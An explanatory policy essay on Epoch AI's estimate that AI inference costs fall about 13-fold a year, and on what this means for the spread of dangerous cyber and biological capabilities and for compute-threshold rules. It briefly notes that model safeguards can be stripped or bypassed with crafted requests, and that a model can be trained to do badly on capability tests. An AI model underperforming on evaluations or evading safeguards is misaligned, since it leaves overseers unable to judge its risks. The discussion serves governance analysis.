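# What Epoch AI's finding of a 13-fold annual fall in AI cost means for the spread of dangerous capabilities and for rules based on computing power

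## What Epoch AI measured and found

The price of AI inference is what it costs to have a trained AI model answer a question or carry out a task. It has dropped steeply since companies began selling access to large language models, the text-producing systems behind products such as ChatGPT. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman and Emberson, 2026), published by the research organisation Epoch AI in September 2026, estimates that the cost of a fixed level of performance falls by about 47% every quarter, or 13-fold every year.

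That number matters for security because some AI capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems, can do damage if misused. A capability that only well-funded organisations can afford to use this year may cost very little two years from now. The number may also matter for regulation, because most legal thresholds for powerful models are based on the computation used to make a model. Epoch measured the price of using a model, which need not change in step with the computation used to make it.

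### Basic terms

Developers train a model by running calculations that adjust its parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it produces. A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, used to train it. The largest recent models took more than 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law or policy imposes requirements on a model or its developer.

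Inference means running a finished model. *Explaining inference cost* (Rijo, 2026) defines its cost as the compute and money that go into each answer to a request. Providers usually charge by the token, a piece of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. A developer pays for training up front, and that cost stays the same however many questions the model later answers, while the total cost of inference grows with each question.

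A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, scored the same way for every model so that researchers can compare them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own or rented machines. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and sell access over the internet, so they can monitor customers' requests and refuse some of them. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can give a small, cheap model much of the ability of a large, expensive one.

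### From test scores to a rate of decline

Roodman and Emberson tracked what they call the price of thought, the lowest cost at which any available model reaches a given score on a given benchmark. They followed it on five benchmarks over three years. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises their method.

The benchmarks cover science, mathematics and games of skill. The main one is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam with PhD-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The others include FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, and a set of chess puzzles. Roodman and Bye give one range of results for mathematics and another for games, so there are presumably two benchmarks of each kind. Judging by Epoch AI's list of in-house tests, the most likely candidates for the other two are OTIS Mock AIME,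 a set of problems in the style of an American school competition, and Mystery Game Puzzles.

The researchers fixed a level of performance on each benchmark. For GPQA Diamond the level was 81.25%, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast it could reshape* (2026). Each question has four possible answers, so blind guessing earns 25%. The researchers may have chosen 81.25% because it is exactly three quarters of the way from 25% to a perfect score.

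For each date, they then found the cheapest model available by that time that scored at or above the level. Suppose three models are on sale. One scores 85% at 10 cents per question, one scores 82% at 2 cents, and one scores 70% at a tenth of a cent. The price of thought at the 81.25% level is 2 cents, because the second model is the cheapest that reaches that level. A new model that scored 95% at 50 cents would leave this price unchanged, but one that scored 83% at half a cent would cut it by three quarters.

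The price of reaching a given level of capability therefore falls in steps. It is undefined until some model first reaches that level, then stays flat until a cheaper model does the same. Epoch AI fitted a trend to these steps to estimate a rate of decline. On a logarithmic scale, where each mark on the axis is ten times the one below it, a price that falls by a constant percentage each year forms a straight line, and the slope of that line gives the rate.

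The trend is only a rough fit for FrontierMath. TechSpot reports that the cost of reaching the chosen level on that benchmark barely changed between 2025 and mid-2026, then dropped sharply. An estimate made in the spring of 2026 would have shown almost no decline in the cost of hard mathematics, only months before it collapsed. An average fall of 13-fold a year can include both flat periods and sudden drops, so it is a poor guide to what any single capability will cost next quarter.

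Epoch measured cost in dollars per question, which can fall because a newer model needs fewer tokens to reach the answer, because each token takes less computing, or because the provider cuts its prices. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, from March 2025, used the price of a million tokens instead. It found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year across six benchmarks, and 40-fold a year for matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions. Price per token can be misleading because "reasoning" models write out long chains of working before they answer, and so use many more tokens on each question. Cost per question accounts for this, so the newer 13-fold figure is better founded. It is also much lower than the 900-fold figure, which was the top of a range that Epoch warned might not last.

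### What a 47% fall per quarter adds up to

If a price falls by 47% each quarter, 53% of it remains each time, so after four quarters it is 0.53 to the fourth power, or about 0.079, of the starting price. That is a fall of a little under 13-fold. Over two years, a 13-fold annual fall compounds to 169-fold. (Compounding the quarterly figure gives about 161-fold because 47% is rounded.) At this pace the price halves roughly every three months and drops by a factor of ten in just under eleven months. Roodman and Bye compare it to a new car whose sticker price goes from $50,000 to $296 in two years.

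The average hides a good deal of variation, both between subjects and over the life of a performance level:

| What Roodman and Bye measured | Fall per quarter | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| All benchmarks together | 47% | 13-fold |
| Game puzzles | 39–43% | 7- to 10-fold |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16- to 19-fold |
| Any level, when a model first reaches it | 66% | 75-fold |
| The same level two years later | 32% | 4.7-fold |

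Quarterly percentages understate the difference between these rates. After two years, a question that initially cost one dollar to answer would cost about 2 cents if the cost fell 39% a quarter and about 0.3 cents if it fell 52%, a sevenfold difference.

The slowdown with age matters more for the spread of capabilities than the gap between subjects does. When a model first reaches a given level, the price of that level is falling 75-fold a year. Two years later, it is falling 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye do not give the path in between, but if the rate slows smoothly on a logarithmic scale, the price would fall about 37-fold in the first year and about 9-fold in the second, or some 350-fold in all. That is twice the drop that a steady 13-fold rate gives, and most of it comes early. The 13-fold average therefore probably understates how fast the price of a new capability falls in its first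 year.

Roodman and Bye offer a possible explanation for the pattern. The first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until competition and better technology push the price down, an effect that weakens over time. If they are right, part of the early fall reflects shrinking profit margins rather than technical progress. In a comment on their summary, Nils H. Lehr pointed out that investors have let AI companies run at a loss, so some of the fall may be a subsidy to users, and he suggested adding the losses back in. Users benefit from a lower price whatever its cause, but these effects would make price a less reliable guide to how much computing an answer took.

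### The 725-fold example

The study's most quoted example is the falling cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond. Roodman and Bye estimate that an OpenAI reasoning model released on 31 January 2025 could reach that score for an average of 30 cents per question. Just under 18 months later, another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, matched it for 0.04 cents per question. They put the fall at 725-fold.

The first model Epoch priced was probably o3-mini, although Roodman and Bye call it o3. TechSpot and Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, repeat that name with the January date. But OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, on 31 January 2025, and did not release the full o3 until April. If Epoch did mean the full o3, the same fall took about 15 months instead of nearly 18, so the decline was steeper.

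Either way, the cost in this example fell much faster than average. It fell 725-fold in slightly under 18 months, or slightly more than 80-fold a year. At a steady 13-fold annual rate, it would have fallen only 47-fold over 18 months.

The fall was this steep partly because the level was new. At the start of 2025, a score of 75% was close to the best that any model on sale could manage, so the example begins in the steep early phase that Roodman and Bye describe. But on the smooth slowdown sketched above, the price of a new level would fall about 140-fold in its first 18 months, and this one fell five times further. The rest of the difference probably comes from the choice of endpoints. The comparison starts with a model that was expensive to run, ends with the release of an exceptionally cheap one, and ignores everything between them, whereas a fitted trend uses all the points. The fall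 is real and shows what can happen to the price of a capability within a year and a half, but it would be much too high as a forecast for the next capability.

Both models in the example come from the same company. Tabarrok, an economist, takes this as a reason to think that the threat from open models is smaller than it appears, because the companies at the frontier also keep making any given level of performance cheaper to run. The study picks the cheapest model regardless of who makes it, so the 13-fold figure does not separate models that run on a company's own servers from models that run from downloaded weights. A fall in price therefore does not by itself mean that a capability has left the control of the leading developers. If the cheapest model runs on a company's servers, the company can still refuse a request or close an account, which nobody can do if the model runs from downloaded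 weights.

### The comparison with other technologies

Roodman and Emberson compare the fall in AI cost with the cost histories of four other technologies and conclude that none of them ever became cheaper as fast. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, lists the years each series covers. The last column of the table below is calculated from the ratios, using a 13-fold annual fall for AI.

| Technology | Years in the series | How many times faster AI's price fell | Implied fall per year |
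|---|---|---|---|
| AI at fixed performance | 2021–2026 | – | 92% |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2022 | 4 | about 47% |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 6 | about 35% |
| Lithium batteries | 1991–2024 | 18 | about 13% |
| Electricity | 1892–1973 | 54 | about 5% |

The battery figures show that "times faster" here compares the slopes of two lines on a logarithmic chart. TechSpot reports that the cost of lithium batteries fell about 100-fold between 1991 and 2024, or about 13% a year. Dividing the logarithm of AI's annual fall by the logarithm of the batteries' annual fall gives the ratio of 18. The price of a given level of AI performance drops in three months by about as much as the price of sequencing DNA dropped in an average year.

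The comparison has weaknesses. Epoch's own measurements for AI begin in 2023. For earlier years, the researchers estimated prices from other research and extrapolated trends, so a good part of the five-year series is reconstructed. Roodman and Bye describe this earlier evidence as coarser, but it suggests that the same rate goes back to November 2021, when OpenAI made its GPT-3 model generally available. The computing data stop in 2001 and the electricity data in 1973.

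The series also differ greatly in length. AI's cost has fallen the fastest on this evidence, but five years at 13-fold a year make a total fall of roughly 370,000-fold, while the cost of computing fell by a factor of hundreds of billions over about six decades. AI is also harder to compare because an exam score only stands in for what buyers want, whereas a kilowatt-hour was the same good in 1973 as in 1892. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy, both for AI's market cost and for how that cost compares with other technologies, and they believe their numbers are reasonably representative but not exact.

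None of this undermines the main finding. Even the slowest rate in the study for game puzzles, 7-fold a year, is well above the implied rate for DNA sequencing, a little under 2-fold. Whether the fall in AI cost is the fastest on record also matters less for policy than how fast it is.

### What the price of thought leaves out

The five benchmarks test science, mathematics and games. None of them tests whether a model can break into a network or plan the production of a pathogen. The fall in the price of answering PhD-level biology questions suggests that help with dangerous biology may be getting cheaper too, since some of the same knowledge is useful for both. But closed models often refuse dangerous requests, and getting around a refusal takes time and skill. Many harmful projects also need equipment, materials or practical experience, which cheaper tokens don't provide.

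The measurements also leave out long tasks. Exam questions are short and have answers that a program can check. AI agents, which are models that work through many steps on their own using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, may fail partway and have to start again. The relevant price for their work is the cost of a completed task, including failed attempts. In *The Price of Intelligence*, a study of posted prices, Zhu (2026) finds that the buyer's price per completed task has stopped falling.

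The price of thought is the cost of the cheapest model that reaches a given level, so work at a level no model has reached does not yet have one. Epoch AI's publication list, *Our latest work*, reports that Kelly Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's office in November 2026. The six included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two leaders on Epoch's general capability index, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

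The statement that "AI is getting cheaper" holds only for levels of performance that the best models have already surpassed. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate that the cost of a fixed level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, rises 3- to 18-fold a year.

Epoch's figure does not measure the cost of training, which is the omission with the largest consequences for regulation. Leading companies are spending more on computing. Epoch puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. That sum covers running models for customers as well as training new ones, so it does not isolate the cost of training either. It does show that a company's computing bill can grow rapidly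 while the price per answer falls.

Engineers use a rule of thumb that training a standard language model takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data, while producing one token with the finished model takes about 2 × N operations. The amount of training data therefore affects the compute needed for training but not the compute needed for each token of output. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens requires about 6 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute and about 200 billion operations per token of output. A model with 20 billion parameters trained on 50 trillion tokens requires the same training compute but only 40 billion operations per token of output, a fifth as many. The two models will not perform identically, but developers do make this kind of trade, because a smaller model trained on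 more data is cheaper to serve to millions of customers. A regulator who counted training FLOP would see no difference between the two models, even though the smaller one costs much less to use.

Distillation separates the two costs further. A developer may use a vast amount of compute to train a large model, then train a small one on its outputs. The small model is cheap to run and its own training may use only modest compute, but it could not have become as good without the large one. Whether its training compute is low or high depends on whether the large model's is included.

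The 13-fold fall has several causes, which have different implications for a threshold in FLOP. Better training methods can reduce the number of operations that a given capability needs, so a model below the threshold can do what once required a model above it. Cheaper chips lower the dollar cost of those operations but not their number, so they make the threshold easier for new developers to reach without weakening its link to capability. Thinner profit margins, subsidies, and smaller models trained for longer can all lower the price of use without changing training compute. Roodman and Bye's figures do not show how much each cause contributed.

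The price of use determines how many people can afford a capability once a model that has it is available to them, and how much of it they can buy. Stewart reports an estimate by Epoch's Jason Li that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run about 30 to 170 million agents at once on frontier models, or almost 2 billion on cheaper ones. The price of use is therefore directly relevant to the spread of dangerous capabilities, subject to the reservations about exams and refusals. Its relevance to laws based on training compute is indirect and depends on a question the Epoch study leaves open, which is how much of the fall in price comes from changes that also reduce the computation needed to train a model of the same ability.

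## The case that dangerous capabilities will soon reach many actors

Some researchers conclude from falling costs that society should prepare for dangerous capabilities to reach criminal groups and individuals, even if every leading developer behaves responsibly. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents the reasoning as a small mathematical model. The paper is about the cost of training, whereas the 13-fold annual fall is in the price of use, but the logic is the same for both.

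### From money to performance

Pilz and colleagues split the path from money to performance into two steps. A developer spends i dollars on compute, and the chips on the market turn that sum into b operations, so b = f_h(i). The function f_h is hardware price performance, the number of operations that a given sum buys. Training methods then turn the operations into a model with performance p = f_a(b), where f_a is algorithmic efficiency, the performance that a given amount of compute yields. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

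p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i)

where f_c combines chips and methods into a single curve that relates dollars to performance. Performance here means something directly measurable, such as a language model's error in predicting the next word. A capability is what the model can do in the world as a result, such as solving a programming problem. Performance improves smoothly, but capabilities may appear abruptly, so the curve alone does not show when a dangerous one will arrive.

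Older figures for the fall in training costs are well below 13-fold a year. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that hardware price performance doubled about every two years, and that the operations needed to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together these rates imply that the cost of training to a fixed accuracy fell about 3.6-fold a year. Their two examples show similar declines. Training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall of about 3.2-fold a year.

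Chips contributed the smaller share, and they probably still do. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100, which Nvidia launched in 2016. Over nine years that is roughly 1.5-fold a year. (The gain in running finished models may be larger, since Stewart notes that raw chip speed can greatly understate improvements in inference.)

Pilz and colleagues argue that, because performance rises with investment, an improvement in efficiency has two effects. Suppose that last year $10 million was just enough to reach some level of performance. If the same sum buys a better model this year, a smaller sum must be enough for the old level. They call this the access effect, and over time it lets more actors reach any given level. A developer who still spends $10 million gets more performance than before, which is the performance effect. The biggest spenders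 can therefore stay ahead while everyone else catches up to the leaders' earlier level.

### Three actors and one capability

Pilz and colleagues imagine three kinds of actor to show how a capability spreads. Large compute investors spend heavily to push the frontier forward. Secondary actors, such as companies that build AI into their products, invest significantly without trying to lead. Compute-limited actors include individuals, academics and small collaborative projects. They assume that a model gains "Capability X" once its performance passes a certain level.

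At first, nobody can train a model with Capability X. As training becomes more efficient, the large investor's budget becomes enough, then the secondary actor's, and eventually an individual's. By then the large investor has much more capable models, but Capability X is as useful to the individual as it was to the first company that had it. If X is the ability to do serious harm, the large investor's lead does not remove the danger.

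The example has no numbers, so suppose the three can spend $100 million, $1 million and $10,000, and the cost of training falls 3.6-fold a year. The cost then takes about 3.6 years to fall a hundredfold, so the individual reaches Capability X a little over seven years after the large investor. If the cost fell 13-fold a year, the gap would be 3.6 years.

The example assumes that each actor's spending stays constant, that all actors benefit equally from new methods, and that actors can use only models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues later drop all three assumptions. Leading companies have greatly increased their spending, which lets them reach a capability sooner but does not delay anyone else. They also keep many of their methods secret, which slows others down. The third assumption probably matters most, because actors can gain a capability sooner by using a model somebody else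 trained. An individual need not wait until a training run costs $10,000 if a company sells access to a suitable model, publishes its weights or has them stolen.

GPT-3 shows how far the ability to train a once-exceptional model can spread. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that, within about four years of GPT-3's release, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than it used. This ability is still far from reaching individuals, and growing budgets, rather than falling costs, explain part of the spread.

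### How long a price takes to reach a budget

The same reasoning gives a date for the price of use. If a task costs C now and the cost falls r-fold a year, it will cost C divided by r^t after t years. Setting that equal to a budget B and solving for t gives

t = ln(C/B) / ln(r)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

In July 2026 Anthropic announced an attack on HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or website is genuine. HAWK was a candidate for a US government standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halves its key strength. Few people can do this kind of research, but according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000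 in usage costs. The one researcher supervising the work had a background in theoretical computer science but no expertise in that branch of cryptography, and mostly helped to manage the project. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack put no working system at risk.

The table shows how many years it would take for the cost of work like this to fall to a given amount. The 13-fold rate is Epoch's average, and the 5-fold rate is the low end of the range that Gundlach and colleagues estimated. The 2.1-fold rate comes from Zhu's quality-adjusted price index, whose natural logarithm fell by 0.73 a year.

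| Annual fall in cost | Years to $10,000 | Years to $1,000 | Years to $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 5-fold | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 2.1-fold | 3.2 | 6.3 | 9.5 |

At the fastest of these rates the price would reach $1,000 in the spring of 2028, and at the slowest in late 2032.

A large error in the starting cost changes these dates little. The $100,000 paid for an attempt that worked, and an attacker would not know in advance which targets have a weakness to find. If nine attempts fail for every one that succeeds, the true cost is $1 million. If costs fall 13-fold a year, this delays the date by less than eleven months. An error in the rate of decline matters far more, as the table shows.

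The rate is also the weakest part of the calculation, because applying the 13-fold figure to HAWK assumes that a trend measured on exam questions and puzzles also holds for days of original research by a team of AI agents. If the price of a completed task has stopped falling, as Zhu found, then r is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the formula gives no date. But Roodman and Bye measured a steeper early fall for new levels of performance. If that fall slows smoothly, it would shorten the wait for a hundredfold fall from 1.8 years to about 1.4.

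Usage costs also leave out human labour, which isn't getting cheaper nearly as fast. Anthropic used the same model to improve an attack on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. The model found the attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because the researchers could run it from start to finish and see that it worked. Checking would also be easier for many real attackers, since a break-in either succeeds or fails.

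### Capabilities that their owners guard

Hardly anyone outside Anthropic could have bought the HAWK attack for $100,000 in July 2026. The blog post *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026), written the day after the announcement, describes Mythos as still unreleased. The formula gives the date when an actor could afford a capability, but the actor cannot get it if the owner does not sell it or sells it only to vetted customers.

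People who expect rapid spread can reply that guarding one model does not stop other developers from building an equally capable one. In November 2026, Stewart and colleagues at Epoch reported a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users, which is probably easier than finding an unknown flaw. Even so, such attacks could matter widely because Firefox has over 200 million users, and no decision by Anthropic about Mythos could have prevented this ability from becoming available elsewhere.

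The owner may also lose the model to a leak or theft. Bernardi and colleagues point out that the weights of Meta's Llama leaked online a week after the company began sharing them with researchers on request. Barnett and Scher (2025) judged in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that AI projects fell far short of the security needed to stop a determined state. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a likely cause of human extinction, so they have reason to take a demanding view of security. But few people in the field would dispute this judgement.

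Some owners also publish their models' weights, and they cannot take them back afterwards. If even one capable developer publishes its weights, everyone can have the model. Bernardi and colleagues add that a small team with the weights can often remove a model's safeguards cheaply, and that users without the weights can bypass many safeguards with carefully worded requests.

This reply seems strong over several years but weaker over several months. An actor gains a capability only once a model that has it is both available to that actor and affordable to use. In the Firefox test, a small group could already have afforded the cost, so availability had probably been the tighter constraint. For capabilities of that kind, the lag between closed and open-weight models matters more than exactly how fast prices fall.

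### Adapting before the capability is common

If capabilities spread no matter what their first owners do, one response is to make society harder to hurt. Bernardi and colleagues distinguish measures that change which capabilities exist and who gets them from adaptation, which reduces the damage once a capability has spread. Their main argument for adaptation is that a rule tied to a fixed level of capability covers more and more people as costs fall, and might eventually apply to individual citizens. They think enforcing such a rule would be impractical and undesirable. Restrictions also block good uses, since a model that refuses to discuss virology is less useful to medical students as well as to terrorists.

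Bernardi and colleagues trace harm through five stages: the development of a capability, its spread, its use, the first harm and the wider impact. Adaptation targets the last three. In the case of a terrorist attack on a power grid, avoidance means making an attempt less likely, which governments can do through better detection and agreements to prosecute attackers across borders. Defence means making the attempt fail, for example by using AI to find and patch flaws before the attackers do. Remedy means limiting the damage after an attack succeeds, and includes backup power for hospitals and rehearsed plans for restarting the grid.

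Adaptation requires early warning, and testing may not provide it. In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, the speaker points out that reasoning models do better the more money a user spends on running them. An evaluator with a small budget may therefore miss an ability that a richer user can already get from the same model. If costs fall 13-fold a year, the time formula suggests that an evaluator who spends $100,000 on a task can see what $1,000 will buy 1.8 years later.

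Defenders also need a defence that works and that they can afford. In computer security they often have one, because the AI that finds a flaw can help to fix it. The prospects look worse in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein-design model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone made with a weaker one. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on defence for much the same reason.

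Even where a defence exists, institutions have to put it in place before attackers have the capability. HAWK is close to the best case. Anthropic told the designers about the attack in June, more than a month before publishing it, and since nobody was using HAWK, no production software had to change. A similar weakness in a cipher already in use would be far harder to deal with. Standardising signatures and encryption that can resist quantum computers has taken nearly a decade, and replacing old systems takes longer. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of smoking, where society took decades to act on harms that were already widely understood. The price of an AI capability might fall a hundredfold in two years, so adaptation that slow would come much too late.

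They define resilience as the capacity to adapt by repeatedly identifying risks, choosing responses and checking whether they work. This requires money, technical staff and cooperation between countries, which an approaching threat does not automatically produce. Their recommendations include releasing new models in stages to give defenders more time, so even the case for adaptation relies on some control over who gets a capability first.

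### Restricting development while compute is still scarce

Barnett and Scher propose a different response to the prospect of dangerous capabilities spreading widely. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide. They favour eventually using it for a moratorium that could last decades. They worry more about humans losing control of AI systems than about criminals misusing them, but spread makes both problems worse. A halt would have to bind every additional actor who can do frontier research.

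Compute is the obvious thing to control at present. Training an advanced model takes many specialised chips. Governments can count these chips and detect large concentrations of them, and only a few companies make the chips and the equipment used to produce them. Barnett and Scher warn that this is "not guaranteed in the future". Better algorithms may cut the number of chips that a dangerous project needs, developers may learn to spread training over many small sites, and more countries may make their own chips. If the operations required halve every nine months, as they did for image recognition, a project that needs 10,000 chips today will need only 100 of the same chips in five years. Inspectors would find the smaller project much harder to detect. The argument for acting early is that the same controls will achieve less if governments wait.

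Early restriction can work only if dangerous capabilities continue to require large amounts of compute, and in biology they may not. Pilz and colleagues note that the protein-structure model AlphaFold took about 10^20 operations to train, roughly a thousandth as many as GPT-3, and similar tools could help someone design a pathogen. Restriction must also come before dangerous model weights are public. Barnett and Scher say it is an open question how much spread would make an Off Switch unworkable.

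The major powers would have to agree, too. A halt in the United States alone might buy some time if American companies had a large enough lead over Chinese ones, but Barnett and Scher do not expect a unilateral halt to be stable for long. They conceded in May 2025 that there was not enough political will for a halt, so they ask governments to build the means of stopping before deciding whether to stop. They also acknowledge that central control of compute could serve an authoritarian government, and argue that many countries should share control of the Off Switch to reduce that risk.

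Whether algorithms would keep improving during a moratorium seems the hardest condition to assess. If researchers keep finding more efficient methods, existing chips will become sufficient for dangerous work, and governments will have to monitor ever smaller quantities of them. Barnett and Scher suggest that progress might slow because new ideas get harder to find and researchers working illegally would have little compute for experiments, but nobody has tested this. Pilz and colleagues doubt that a pause could hold indefinitely, since the access effect would gradually bring dangerous models within reach of more actors.

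The two policies are partly compatible. Barnett and Scher expect a long moratorium to give society time to adapt, and a government could reasonably support adaptation for software flaws while wanting tighter limits on models that help with pathogens. Some of the most useful protections against pathogens may be controls on materials and equipment rather than on AI. Pilz and colleagues suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and controlling laboratory equipment, which would make a weapon harder to build even if everyone had the knowledge.

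## The case that overseeing the largest developers still works

Falling costs would matter less for safety if governments and companies always had time to study and prepare for new capabilities before they spread. A government could then leave most developers alone and concentrate on the few companies likely to produce the next dangerous capability. Pilz and colleagues use their model, which also supports the case for rapid spread, to argue that overseeing the biggest spenders on compute can address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

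Two other papers supply much of the detail. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains what a threshold in FLOP is for, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why chips are easier for governments to control than data or algorithms. Lennart Heim is an author of all three papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be.

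### Why new capabilities start with a few companies

Better efficiency helps the leaders as well as those who follow, so the leaders would stay ahead even if every developer's spending stayed constant. Instead, the leaders' spending has risen steeply. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page of running estimates, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4- to 6-fold), and that training cost has grown 3.5-fold a year.

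These rates are consistent with Epoch's estimate that AI chips deliver 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year, since 3.5 times 1.49 is about 5.2. Most of the growth in training compute therefore comes from larger budgets, and the rest from better chips.

Two developers who can afford the same training run today would have very different amounts of compute in two years if one kept its budget constant and the other followed the frontier trend. The first could use 2.2 times as much as today and the second 25 times as much, an elevenfold advantage. Better training methods would leave that advantage in place if both developers had them, but often one doesn't. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described the architecture and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost no such details about GPT-4 in 2023.

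Few organisations can keep up with a training cost that grows 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of a training run rises from $100 million, about what GPT-4 reportedly cost, to $4.3 billion in three years. A regulator can therefore guess fairly well who will train the next frontier model.

Training compute cannot keep growing 5-fold a year forever, because Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. While that gap lasts, the largest training runs have to use a growing share of the world's new chips or run for longer. The leading developers have been increasing their share. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4-fold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Once the leaders can no longer increase their share, their lead in compute will grow more slowly and may shrink.

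### A period of warning

The lead gives everyone else time to prepare. Suppose a company finds that its newest model can take over a common type of industrial control system, and for some months nobody else has a model that can. The company can tell the government, which can warn operators to repair or disconnect their systems. By the time criminals get a similar model, they have fewer targets. Anthropic followed roughly this course when it gave HAWK's designers early notice.

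For computer attacks, the time available is currently about half a year. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight model in October 2026 had the cyber capabilities that closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. Oversight can add some time at the start. A company knows in advance that it will train a large model, and it usually has the finished model for a while before customers do. If the company has to notify a regulator before training, the regulator can have testers ready on the day training ends.

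A faster fall in training costs shortens the warning unless the leaders' spending grows to match. When training costs fall 3.6-fold a year, a hundredfold lead in spending gives about 3.6 years of warning. If they fell 13-fold a year, the same warning would require a ten-thousandfold lead. Epoch's 13-fold figure is for the price of using AI, so training costs are probably falling more slowly. But the lead needed for the same warning grows very quickly as the rate of decline rises.

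The warning also depends on the company noticing the capability. Pilz and colleagues concede that developers may miss some dangerous abilities, which would then be discovered only after many people, including malicious ones, had the model. They want governments to require thorough evaluation of the largest models and to set up channels for companies to share their findings. They also want companies to assess what would happen if a capability spread, which is a separate question from whether their own product is safe.

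The warning period ends the day the company publishes the model's weights. For anyone who relies on this argument, the decision to release weights is probably the most important one to oversee.

### A threshold as a first filter

A regulator has to choose which models to examine before anyone knows which ones are dangerous. Heim and Koessler recommend using a compute threshold as an "initial filter". Under their proposal, a developer whose planned model will exceed the threshold must notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results determine which safeguards it needs. Exceeding the threshold might also trigger temporary precautions, which the developer could drop if the tests show they are unnecessary.

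Heim and Koessler call training compute, measured in FLOP, a "very crude proxy" for risk because it predicts harm only through a series of imprecise steps. Compute predicts a model's loss, which is its error at a task such as guessing the next word. Loss predicts what the model can do, which in turn predicts how much harm it might cause. That harm also depends on who wants to attack and how well society can cope.

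Training compute is a crude measure, but developers can easily estimate it before training begins. As a rule of thumb, training takes 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A developer planning a model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of data therefore knows that it will need about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Nobody can test the model's capabilities at that stage, because it doesn't exist yet.

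Outsiders can also check how much compute a developer uses. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would take 5,000 of these chips ten and a half weeks, and longer in practice because chips rarely reach full speed. A cloud company that rents out the chips can see a job of that size without seeing the developer's code or data. Cheating is also difficult, because a developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model. It is easier to cheat on a capability test by training the model to do badly on it.

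Because compute is such a rough guide, Heim and Koessler think the duties attached to it should be fairly light. They estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million, so a developer above that line could easily afford to submit a notification and run a set of tests. Regulators in other fields use similar filters. The European Union applies extra duties to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, although a user count does not measure harm either.

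Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the main training run, because later stages such as fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. This advice is now outdated, because their paper came out shortly before the first reasoning models, whose developers put much more computing into the later stages. Heim and Koessler did recognise that improvements after pre-training could be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, and suggested that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower to allow for future improvements.

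### Which way to move the threshold

Whether a regulator should lower or raise a compute threshold over time depends on which models it is meant to cover. Suppose the threshold starts at 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every nine months, as it did for image recognition, then after three years a developer can match a 10^26 FLOP model with about 6 × 10^24. To keep covering that capability, the regulator has to lower the threshold sixteenfold. Over the same three years, the largest training runs, growing 5-fold a year, become 125 times larger. A regulator who only wants to cover frontier models should therefore raise the threshold to about 10^28, which is 2,000 times the lowered threshold.

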